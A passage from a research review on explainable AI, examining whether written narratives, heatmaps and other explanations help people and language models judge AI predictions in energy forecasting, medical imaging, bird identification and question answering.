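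Responses to explanations may also depend on personality. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), people prone to worry and mood swings agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave no explanation than when it gave a real or placebo explanation. More even-tempered people showed no such difference.

Part of what looks like an effect of explanations may come from the AI's verdict itself. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people rate how likely ten health claims were to be true, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw either a poor reason, such as one about cats when the claim was about humans, or a plausible argument written by ChatGPT. More than half of the people who saw only the verdict moved towards it. The kind of reason made some difference, but often less than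 getting a verdict at all. A placebo experiment therefore has to show every group the same verdict.

### Five tasks for language models

The most direct placebo test of narratives based on SHAP values is in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but it used language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives, made 2,730 judgments about 60 weekly forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Their instructions described them as having only a limited background in machine learning and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

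The researchers chose a method that had produced highly rated narratives in their earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). In that study, language models graded 660 narratives for accuracy, helpfulness and relevance to lay and expert readers. Narratives based on SHAP values averaged 4.28 out of 5. Those written without access to feature attributions averaged 4.24 and scored slightly higher for helpfulness (4.38 against 4.30). The graders therefore gave high marks to explanations that could not have described how the model being explained weighed its inputs.

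The new study asked whether such narratives help a reader do something. It had five tasks:

1. Estimate how far off a forecast is: less than 5 per cent, 5 to 15, 15 to 30, or more.
2. Do the same with the real narrative, with one written for a different week, or with none.
3. Predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if the three most influential inputs changed.
4. Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five earlier weeks whose errors were known. Narratives accompanied only the earlier weeks.
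5. Decide whether a forecast is reliable, when some of the inputs are far outside the normal range.

The readers always saw the SHAP values in the comparisons below, so the table shows what a narrative adds to the numbers.

| Task | Correct, no narrative | Correct, narrative | Confidence, no narrative | Confidence, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
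| 2. Size of error, placebo study | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| 3. Effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 4. Learning from examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 5. Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 5. Out-of-range inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the differences in accuracy in the first four tasks was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. In the fourth task, for example, the odds ratio was 1.86 in favour of the narratives, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.75 to 4.61.

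The first result makes narratives look slightly worse than it should. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if they could not extract a confidence rating from it, which happened in 38 of 240 cases with a narrative and 13 of 120 without one. Among the remaining replies, accuracy was 46.5 per cent with the narrative and 46.7 per cent without it.

A more serious problem is that the models could barely do the task. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by 5 to 15 per cent, so a reader who always chose that category would have been right 48.3 per cent of the time. No group in the first two tasks did that well. The inputs and SHAP values may contain too little information about the size of the error for any narrative based on them to help much.

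### What the placebo result supports

The second task is the placebo test. Its placebos were real narratives shuffled between weeks, so that each one described the wrong forecast.

| | No narrative | Placebo | Real narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Confidence, both models | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |

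On average, the real narrative raised confidence by 0.14 points and the placebo by 0.09, so about two-thirds of the gain seems to come from having any text. The researchers conclude that confidence rises because text is present, not because of its content. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages, because the placebo's effect was borderline ($p = 0.051$), while the real narrative's was clear ($p = 0.002$). The difference between the two was not significant ($p = 0.12$), but that doesn't show that they were equal. The researchers ran an equivalence test for accuracy but not for confidence. In the accuracy test, only 43.1 per cent of the probability fell within the range they treated as no real difference, short of the 95 per cent needed to show equivalence.

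Each model responded differently to the real narrative and the placebo, although the averages suggest similar responses. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 points with the real narrative and by only 0.09 with the placebo, so most of its gain came from having the right text. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with the real narrative, but rose by 0.09 with the wrong one.

The placebo also contained relevant information. The narrator's instructions were to explain how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast, and they included the model's average error. One sample narrative includes the sentence "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggests a margin of 25 kWh. Such statements apply about as well to any other week, but a reader who becomes more confident after reading them may be responding to their content.

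The first task offers little support for an effect of prose either. Confidence averaged 3.33 when the models were given only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they were also given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past performance, and 3.92 with the narrative as well. Most of the increase came from the SHAP values and performance data, and the 0.11 added by the narrative was not significant ($p = 0.62$). Overconfidence followed the same pattern, as average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.83 before the narrative was added and to 3.90 after.

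### Fewer warnings about abnormal inputs

The fifth task produced the only significant effect on accuracy. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with extreme values, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm season, and ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The new narratives accurately described the resulting attributions, so checking them against the SHAP table would not have revealed a problem. Readers flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives and 15 per cent with them.

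Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which went from 55 to 29 per cent. GPT-4o hardly ever flagged a forecast, with or without a narrative (0.8 and 5 per cent).

The researchers suggest that the narratives made strange inputs sound reasonable. A simpler possibility is that they made the models more inclined to call any forecast reliable. The share of *normal* forecasts that the readers wrongly flagged also fell, from 5 to 1.7 per cent. Signal detection theory separates a general reluctance to raise the alarm from the ability to tell good cases from bad. It measures that ability as

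$$d' = z(\text{share of bad forecasts flagged}) - z(\text{share of good forecasts flagged})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. This gives

$$\text{no narrative: } -0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 \qquad \text{narrative: } -1.04 + 2.13 = 1.09$$

These values are almost the same, and for DeepSeek-R1 alone they are 1.41 and 1.29. So the models were apparently about as good at telling the forecasts apart as before, but flagged one only on stronger evidence. The outcome is still bad for someone who relies on those warnings, because the readers caught only half as large a share of the faulty forecasts. A system could partly correct for a general reluctance to flag forecasts by asking for a probability and lowering the alarm threshold.

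### Fluency as a sign of credibility

The researchers suggest that the *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory of persuasion from psychology, may explain why text might raise confidence even if readers don't use its content. According to the theory, people judge a message by its arguments when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and otherwise by superficial cues. A fluent, well-organised paragraph could be such a cue, because people usually associate good writing with competence. Language models now write fluently whether or not the prediction is right, so fluency is no longer a reliable sign that it is.

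This would fit the finding that people given added prose often follow wrong predictions more readily. But *Quality Without Usefulness* cannot confirm it because all its narratives were fluent, and the researchers call the mechanism a hypothesis. The study's instructions also told its readers that they could use an explanation to better understand the model's reasoning, which gave them a reason to rely on the text that people might not have.

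No replication with people seems to have appeared yet. A good one would show everyone the same chart and prediction, with one of three texts of equal length: the real narrative, a narrative from another case, or general remarks that fit any case. None should mention how much to trust the prediction. The narrative from another case should match the displayed prediction, or people might notice the mismatch and lose trust. To test the effect of fluency, the study should include a polished and a clumsy version of each text, with the same facts. If people treat fluency as a cue to trust the prediction, polishing even an irrelevant text should raise their confidence.

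Such an experiment would also have to be large. To show that real and placebo texts have about the same effect, the margin must be well below the effect itself. Suppose people's average confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the margin is half the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equality, each group then needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.6^2 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\text{margin}^2}$$

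If the effect is 0.14 points, as found in language models, the margin is 0.07 and each group needs about 1,260 people. If it is 0.35 points, the gain in perceived understanding that Truss and colleagues measured, each group needs about 200. Showing each person several kinds of text would reduce these numbers, but people who have seen a real narrative may recognise the placebo.

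## When the advice or the explanation is wrong: text and images in chest X-ray reading

In the electricity study, language models caught fewer faulty forecasts when they had a narrative to read. For human readers, the most detailed comparison of written and visual explanations comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's suggestions on chest X-rays. All had some training in reading X-rays, but none was a fully qualified radiologist.

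### Eighty X-rays in four formats

For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was definitely, maybe or not present. Each person read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. A single classifier made all the predictions, though participants believed they were working with four different AI models. The classifier was correct on 14 of the 20 X-rays in each format. Across participants, every X-ray appeared equally often in each format.

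The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, an attribution method which colours the areas of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The text came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports. This model received the predicted finding along with the image, so it wrote an explanation for that finding whether or not the patient had it.

Three experienced radiologists decided which predictions were right and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. If the prediction was wrong, they scored how well the explanation pointed to signs relevant to the suggested finding. These scores do not measure faithfulness, so a heatmap centred on the patient's shoulder may get a low score even if it accurately shows what drove the prediction.

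Kayser and colleagues then sorted the cases by whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation scored above or below the median, and gave an example of each combination. An *opacity* is a pale area on the X-ray.

| | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | More correct | The AI suggests pneumonia. The text describes an opacity in the lower right lung and mentions pneumonia as a possible cause. |
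| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The AI suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The text describes patchy opacities at the base of the lungs but names atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, before aspiration. |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs. The text describes opacities near the centre of both lungs and lists four possible causes, with bleeding last. |
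| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The AI suggests atelectasis. The text attributes streaky opacities at the base of the lungs to it, and the radiologists give the explanations low scores. |

The misleading example shows how a largely correct explanation can support a wrong answer. A reader who looks for the opacities may well find them, but they don't favor bleeding over the other three causes.

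### More errors with text when the advice was wrong

Kayser's doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), reports the accuracy of participants' answers in more detail. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between X-rays.

| | Advice alone | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
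| All X-rays | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Right advice | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong advice | 53.1% | 52.7% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
| Convincing | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Confusing | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Revealing | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. In all of them, participants scored below the 70 per cent they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

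When the advice was wrong, people with text were 6.2 points less accurate than people with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both ($p < 0.05$ for each). They agreed with the AI in 67.3 per cent of all cases, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other formats. As in the loan example, gains on right advice offset the losses on wrong advice. Compared with the heatmap, the text changed accuracy by roughly

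$$0.7 \times 3.1 - 0.3 \times 6.3 \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

It is less certain that text is worse than no explanation. When the advice was wrong, people with text were 6.7 points less accurate than people with advice alone, but Kayser and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. In the misleading cases, the difference was 10.1 points ($p < 0.05$), but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The AI was wrong about only 24 of the 80 X-rays, so the misleading and revealing results each depend on few images.

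### What the combination added

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation *insightful* if it is more correct and the advice is right, or less correct and the advice is wrong. In these cases, people given both text and a heatmap got 76.5 per cent right. This was 6.3 points more than people with advice alone, a difference that remained significant after the correction. It was also 4.5 points more than people with only the heatmap and 7.1 points more than those with only text. A caption in the paper gives 76.5 per cent as the result for text, but the reported differences fit only the combination.

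In the remaining cases, where a good explanation came with wrong advice or a poor one came with right advice, people with both formats did 3.9 points worse than people with advice alone ($p = 0.06$). A hospital can't show explanations only when they are insightful, because it would first have to know which advice was wrong.

The 6.3-point gain also fits poorly with the overall result. If the two groups of cases were equally large, a gain of 6.3 points in one and a loss of 3.9 in the other would put people with both formats about 1.2 points ahead overall, but they were 0.7 points behind. One likely reason is that the comparison used partly different X-rays. The researchers sorted the combined cases by the score for the combination, but advice alone has no explanation to score, so they sorted its X-rays by the average score of the other three formats. Some of the gain may therefore come from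 easier images.

### Participants preferred the text

After finishing the X-rays, participants ranked the four supposed models from best to worst. Text had the best average rank (1.85), followed by the combination (2.05), advice alone (2.98) and the heatmap (3.11). Slightly more participants ranked the combination first (40.0 per cent, against 38.9 per cent for text), but more also ranked it last (8.9 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for text). On average, participants judged the model with heatmaps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

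Participants also rated text as the most useful explanation while reading the X-rays. As in the experiments with charts, their ratings poorly predicted which format would help them avoid errors.

Some comments explain the low opinion of heatmaps. One participant complained that the colour often lay outside the lungs even though the AI suggested a lung disease. Others were confused when the heatmap highlighted one side of the chest and the text discussed the other. These complaints are reasonable, but the same faults can alert a reader to a wrong prediction.

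Participants spent longer on each X-ray when the advice came with a text explanation. The average was 36.0 seconds with advice alone, 39.6 with the heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so adding a heatmap to the text took only 0.3 seconds more.

### Why a poor heatmap is easier to notice

A heatmap is drawn over the X-ray. If the AI suggests pneumonia but the heatmap highlights an area outside the lungs, a doctor can see that something is wrong, even if they aren't sure what pneumonia would look like in this patient.

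A poor written explanation looks much like a good one because both use the normal vocabulary of radiology. To find the mistake, the reader has to locate the opacity and judge its cause, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. It is even harder because the text model learned to write like radiology reports, which are full of phrases such as "may reflect" and lists of possible causes. An explanation that offers four causes is hard to prove wrong. Even in the convincing example, the text described atelectasis as likely and pneumonia as only possible, yet participants did especially well with it.

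The statistical model supports this account. More correct heatmaps helped people when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong. This difference was significant for heatmaps alone ($p = 0.014$) and for heatmaps combined with text ($p = 0.002$), but not for text alone ($p = 0.27$). When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated the heatmap as more useful the less correct it was, apparently because some of them had used the bad heatmap as a warning. Their ratings of text showed no such pattern.

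Such warnings are often false. In the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people with heatmaps were 6.6 points less accurate than people with text. Misplaced heatmaps are also common. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a classifier with the same basic design as the one in Kayser and colleagues' study. The hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5 per cent of findings, compared with 88.8 per cent for points marked by other radiologists. In a larger set that included these findings, the hottest point was in the right area for 68.7 per cent of the findings the classifier detected. Someone who distrusted every misplaced heatmap would therefore reject about three in ten of its correct detections. Heatmaps from a vision transformer, a newer type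 of classifier, were worse, with 38.1 per cent of hottest points in the right area.

### Skin photographs and the role of expertise

The closest follow-up found a similar effect in people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs or text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to accuracy.

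| | Advice alone | Heatmap | Similar photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Text had the largest benefit and the largest cost. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times out of six, although the overall differences between formats were not significant. Compared with advice alone, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, text would lose its advantage once the share of right predictions $q$ fell below

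$$q = \frac{6.5}{4.8 + 6.5} \approx 0.58$$

Xu and colleagues also had dermatologists score the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy rose 11.7 points more with text than with heatmaps. The public, like Kayser and colleagues' participants, seems to have been less put off by a bad text explanation than by a bad heatmap.

In a second experiment, by contrast, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each photograph, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu thinks experts check an explanation against what they know, while other people can treat it as part of the evidence.

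However, without AI the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy by 21 points. Stronger evidence that expertise helps is that medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. But showing doctors the AI's answer before they had made their own diagnosis raised the share who were right only when the AI was right, and the increase was largest with text, at 19 points. Kayser and colleagues always showed the advice from the start, which may have increased reliance in all their formats.

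### Other evidence from doctors

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and colleagues gave ten readers 100 chest imaging cases with diagnoses and explanations from language models. Better-written explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds of accepting wrong ones by 71 per cent. In one case, a model mistook a benign-type tumour of the lung's lining for a soft-tissue cancer. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

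Text can also help specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got its diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it didn't, so some of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. The experiment did not include heatmaps.

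Across medicine, AI explanations have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with AI advice alone ($p = 0.013$), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies that compared doctors' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

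### From heatmaps to bar charts

These results don't transfer directly to a choice between a SHAP chart and a narrative. A doctor can see whether an explanation marks the right part of an X-ray, but a loan officer has no similar way to check a bar chart. The officer might be suspicious if a strange feature, such as the application number, were at the top, but would not question a long bar for an overdrawn account, even if it were wrong.

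The text in Kayser and colleagues' study also differs from a narrative because it did not describe the heatmap or any other attribution. Rio-Torto (2026) argues in *WeNLEX* that models trained on human-written explanations produce plausible text that isn't faithful to the classifier's reasoning. Kayser and colleagues' study therefore compared an image derived from the classifier with text that imitated radiologists, and the difference in source may matter as much as the difference in format. A faithful narrative would have to mention a strange feature with a large SHAP value, which would give readers a chance to notice it.

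The benefit of combining formats may be harder to reproduce with SHAP values. A heatmap and text from a separately trained model can conflict, which may make a doctor look again. A bar chart and a narrative based on the same table of SHAP values will match even when the prediction is wrong, unless the narrative contains a mistake.

All the errors in the X-ray study occurred naturally. This makes them realistic, but a wrong prediction may also come with a harder image or an unusual disease, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the explanation. Planted-error experiments avoid this problem by changing one detail at a time. The AI also suggested a finding for every X-ray, so all its errors were false alarms. The experiment therefore did not test whether text or heatmaps would help doctors notice a disease that the AI had missed.

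## Whether readers notice mistakes in the prose

A narrator can also add mistakes to a correct attribution. In the sample loan narrative from Martens and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that a tenant had "their own house" and called savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks "significant". It also wrote that the applicant "recently took a loan" of 750 marks, which seems to be the loan that the bank's model had recommended refusing.

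Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first response instead of picking the best of several, so the sample is probably typical of what the model wrote at the time. They describe the narratives as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, and their discussion of the sample doesn't mention the mistake about housing. A reader who trusted the text would wrongly think the bank had turned down a homeowner.

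### Four kinds of mistake

In the loan example from the start of this report, the overdraft raised the predicted risk most, and the short loan lowered it. Each sentence below contains one mistake.

| Mistake | Example | Can prose alone reveal it? | Can a chart beside the prose reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | "The short loan raised the risk, because the monthly payments are higher." | No | Yes, the bar points the other way |
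| Wrong value | "The long loan lowered the risk slightly." | Only to someone who knows the application | Only if the chart prints the loan's length |
| Wrong ranking | "Unemployment raised the risk most." | No | Yes, the overdraft has a longer bar |
| Invented reason | "Low savings raised the risk because the applicant spends carelessly." | No, though a reader may suspect it | No, a chart gives no reasons |

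Applicants can notice a wrong value, such as the length of the loan, because they know what they asked for, and a loan officer can look it up. But neither can tell from the prose that the direction or ranking of a feature's effect is wrong, because that information comes from the attribution. A chart shows it if the feature is included. SHAP's plots merge the smallest contributions or leave them unlabelled, so readers may not be able to use the chart to catch a mistake about a minor feature.

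An invented reason is the hardest to check. A careful reader may notice that the application contains nothing about spending habits, but would have to study the model itself to find out whether it had learned anything similar.

### Mistakes that come with a matching reason

All four kinds of mistake occur in the narratives that Van den Bulck and colleagues collected from five language models. Depending on the model, 93 to almost 100 per cent of feature values were correct, but only 73 to 92 per cent of the top features were ranked correctly. In most ranking errors, the narrative listed the right three features in the wrong order, which a reader cannot detect without the chart.

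Some wrong values would be obvious to the person they describe. In explanations for employees who had received job offers from other companies, GPT-4o mini wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. An employee would know that the claim about offers was false, but a manager reading the same text might not.

The reversed directions are more troubling. In the same data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The employee's years of experience were correct and the reason was sensible, so nothing in the text revealed the mistake.

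Narrators also invented problems when the most important features did not explain a bad prediction. One narrative for a student with no failed classes included the phrase "you've faced challenges in the past". In narratives for other students, GPT-4o mini wrote that their poor health could affect their schoolwork, although its instructions stated that the prediction model had not used health. A complete chart would help here because it would have no bar for health.

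### Counting detections without rewarding suspicion

Suppose researchers mix faulty and sound narratives and ask people to flag the faulty ones. The share of faulty narratives that someone flags is a poor measure of skill, because a person who flags everything scores 100 per cent. The researchers also need the share of sound narratives that the person flags by mistake. The sensitivity index $d'$ from the electricity study takes both shares into account. Three imaginary readers show why this matters:

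| | Flags faulty narratives | Flags sound narratives | $d'$ | Flags that are correct if 5% of narratives are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 7% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 21% |
| Carl | 80% | 80% | 0 | 5% |

Carl catches the most mistakes but can't tell faulty narratives from sound ones at all. Anna catches more than Ben, yet Ben is much better at telling them apart:

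$$\text{Anna: } z(0.60) - z(0.40) \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{Ben: } z(0.50) - z(0.10) \approx 1.28$$

The last column shows the expected results for a bank where one narrative in 20 contains a mistake. Out of 1,000 narratives, Anna would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 380 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30 of her 410 flags would be correct. Ben would flag 25 faulty ones and 95 sound ones. Even his flags would be wrong about four times out of five, and the bank might soon stop acting on them.

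The value of $z$ is infinite for shares of 0 and 100 per cent, which are common when each person sees only a few narratives. A standard correction adds half a flag to the count and one narrative to the total, so 10 flags out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11. Researchers should also ask people to point to the mistake, because otherwise someone who objects to a correct sentence in a faulty narrative will get credit for finding the error.

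### Wrong descriptions and wrong pictures of birds

No experiment seems to have planted mistakes in narratives of SHAP or LIME scores and counted how many people noticed them, with or without the chart. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, name three earlier experiments that compared correct with incorrect explanations. None used such narratives. All three measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, which can show whether a wrong explanation changed people's decisions but not whether they knew it was wrong.

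Two of the three experiments used text. In one, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles, even after the AI's help had ended. The other used logic puzzles and had similar results. Many participants evidently took the wrong text seriously.

The third experiment used both text and pictures. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants answered first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds. Half the explanations were wrong, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The researchers selected the mistakes from the output of real models.

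Some participants read a one-sentence description, such as "this is a small bird with a white belly and a grey head". The description counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. These counted as wrong if at least two showed a different species from the one named. A quiz at the start divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

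| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *AI right: non-experts who replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's* | | |
| Photographs | 91% | 65% |
| Prose | 89% | 86% |
| *AI wrong: experts who kept their own right answer* | | |
| Photographs | 29% | 57% |
| Prose | 49% | 40% |

Wrong photographs made people more sceptical. This helped experts when the AI was wrong, but it led non-experts to give fewer correct answers when the AI was right. For prose, neither difference was statistically significant. This is probably because anyone can see that three photographs show three different birds, but to notice that a description is wrong, a reader has to know that a cerulean warbler doesn't have a grey head. Misplaced heatmaps on X-rays had a similar advantage over poor text.

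However, the result for non-experts who read prose is doubtful. If 86 per cent of them accepted right advice despite a wrong description, they should have got at least 43 per cent of those birds right, because the AI was right about half of them. Morrison and colleagues report only 36.7 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent when the description was correct. Both results can be right only if people often gave up right answers that the AI had just confirmed, which is unlikely. The wrong prose may therefore have affected non-experts more than the table suggests. Morrison and colleagues decline to conclude that either format is better.

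A later paper on the same task, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), reports that whether people tend to think in words or in pictures affects how they decide with each format. The same faulty narrative could therefore mislead some of a bank's staff more than others.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Morrison, Shin and colleagues in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the answer. They were more likely to question the AI when the text and the visual cues conflicted. This last finding is the best available reason to expect a chart to help people catch a narrator's mistakes, since a narrative that reversed a direction or got a ranking wrong would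 conflict with the chart.

### Contradictions that readers can find in the text

Readers without a chart can still notice when a text contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. The participants treated inconsistencies as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable, and they looked for sources to check its answers.

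The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

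Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. People relied on these wrong answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation, so at least some readers noticed the contradictions and drew the right conclusion. But Kim and colleagues had only three such examples, and because the inconsistencies had occurred naturally, the questions may also have differed in other ways, such as how much people already knew about the subject.

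A loan narrative could contradict itself in the same way, for example by calling the loan short in one sentence and long in another. Most of the mistakes that Van den Bulck and colleagues describe don't create such a contradiction, because the narrator adapted the rest of the explanation to fit the mistake, as with the job offers. A more fluent narrator will probably leave fewer contradictions for readers to notice, even when its facts are wrong.

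### Judging answers that people cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers that they can't easily check. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The participants were split into five groups of about 25.

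One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column below is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Accept overall | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 0.16 |
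| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 0.44 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, all four kinds of explanation gave a higher $d'$, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, than the answer alone. The full reasoning gave the highest. The summaries, like the arguments for and against, increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

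The paper also states that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased *false trust*, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Yet this share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent in the group that saw one-sided explanations.

The groups were too small to rank the formats. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two $d'$ values has a standard error of roughly 0.26, or more if each person's judgments tend to be similar. Even the largest gap, 0.41 between the full reasoning and the answer alone, could be due to chance. In a more familiar pattern, people accepted more answers overall when they read a one-sided argument or the full reasoning, but not when they read both sides.

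Some readers may have noticed problems in R1's reasoning. Readers rated the reasoning unhelpful for 43.5 per cent of the answers. They accepted 36 per cent of those answers and judged 67 per cent correctly. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers but judged only 56 per cent correctly. Readers' dissatisfaction with a text can thus be a useful warning, and developers remove that warning if they optimise a narrator for satisfaction.

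### Lower ratings without explicit complaints

Mistakes in an explanation can also lower people's opinion of it, even when they don't point to a particular error. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) had 160 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate a search assistant's answers to ten questions. Most workers also saw the source of each answer, the assistant's confidence and, where relevant, a warning about limitations.

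The researchers planted mistakes in these additions for 64 of the workers. They replaced the source with a passage on the same topic that did not support the answer. They also reversed the confidence scores, so that a good answer came with a low score, and gave warnings unrelated to the answer's real weaknesses. Some workers saw the confidence and the warning as sentences, while others saw the confidence as bars, like a phone's signal indicator, and the warning as a label.

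People rated the answers as less useful when the additions were wrong. They also rated the information about confidence lower, but their ratings of the sources and the warnings did not change reliably. In their written comments, nobody mentioned that the sources failed to support the answers, and some people who had seen faulty additions praised them for encouraging critical thinking. Because the researchers did not ask people to look for mistakes, some may have noticed a mismatch without mentioning it. Still, a designer could not have learned what was wrong from the ratings alone.

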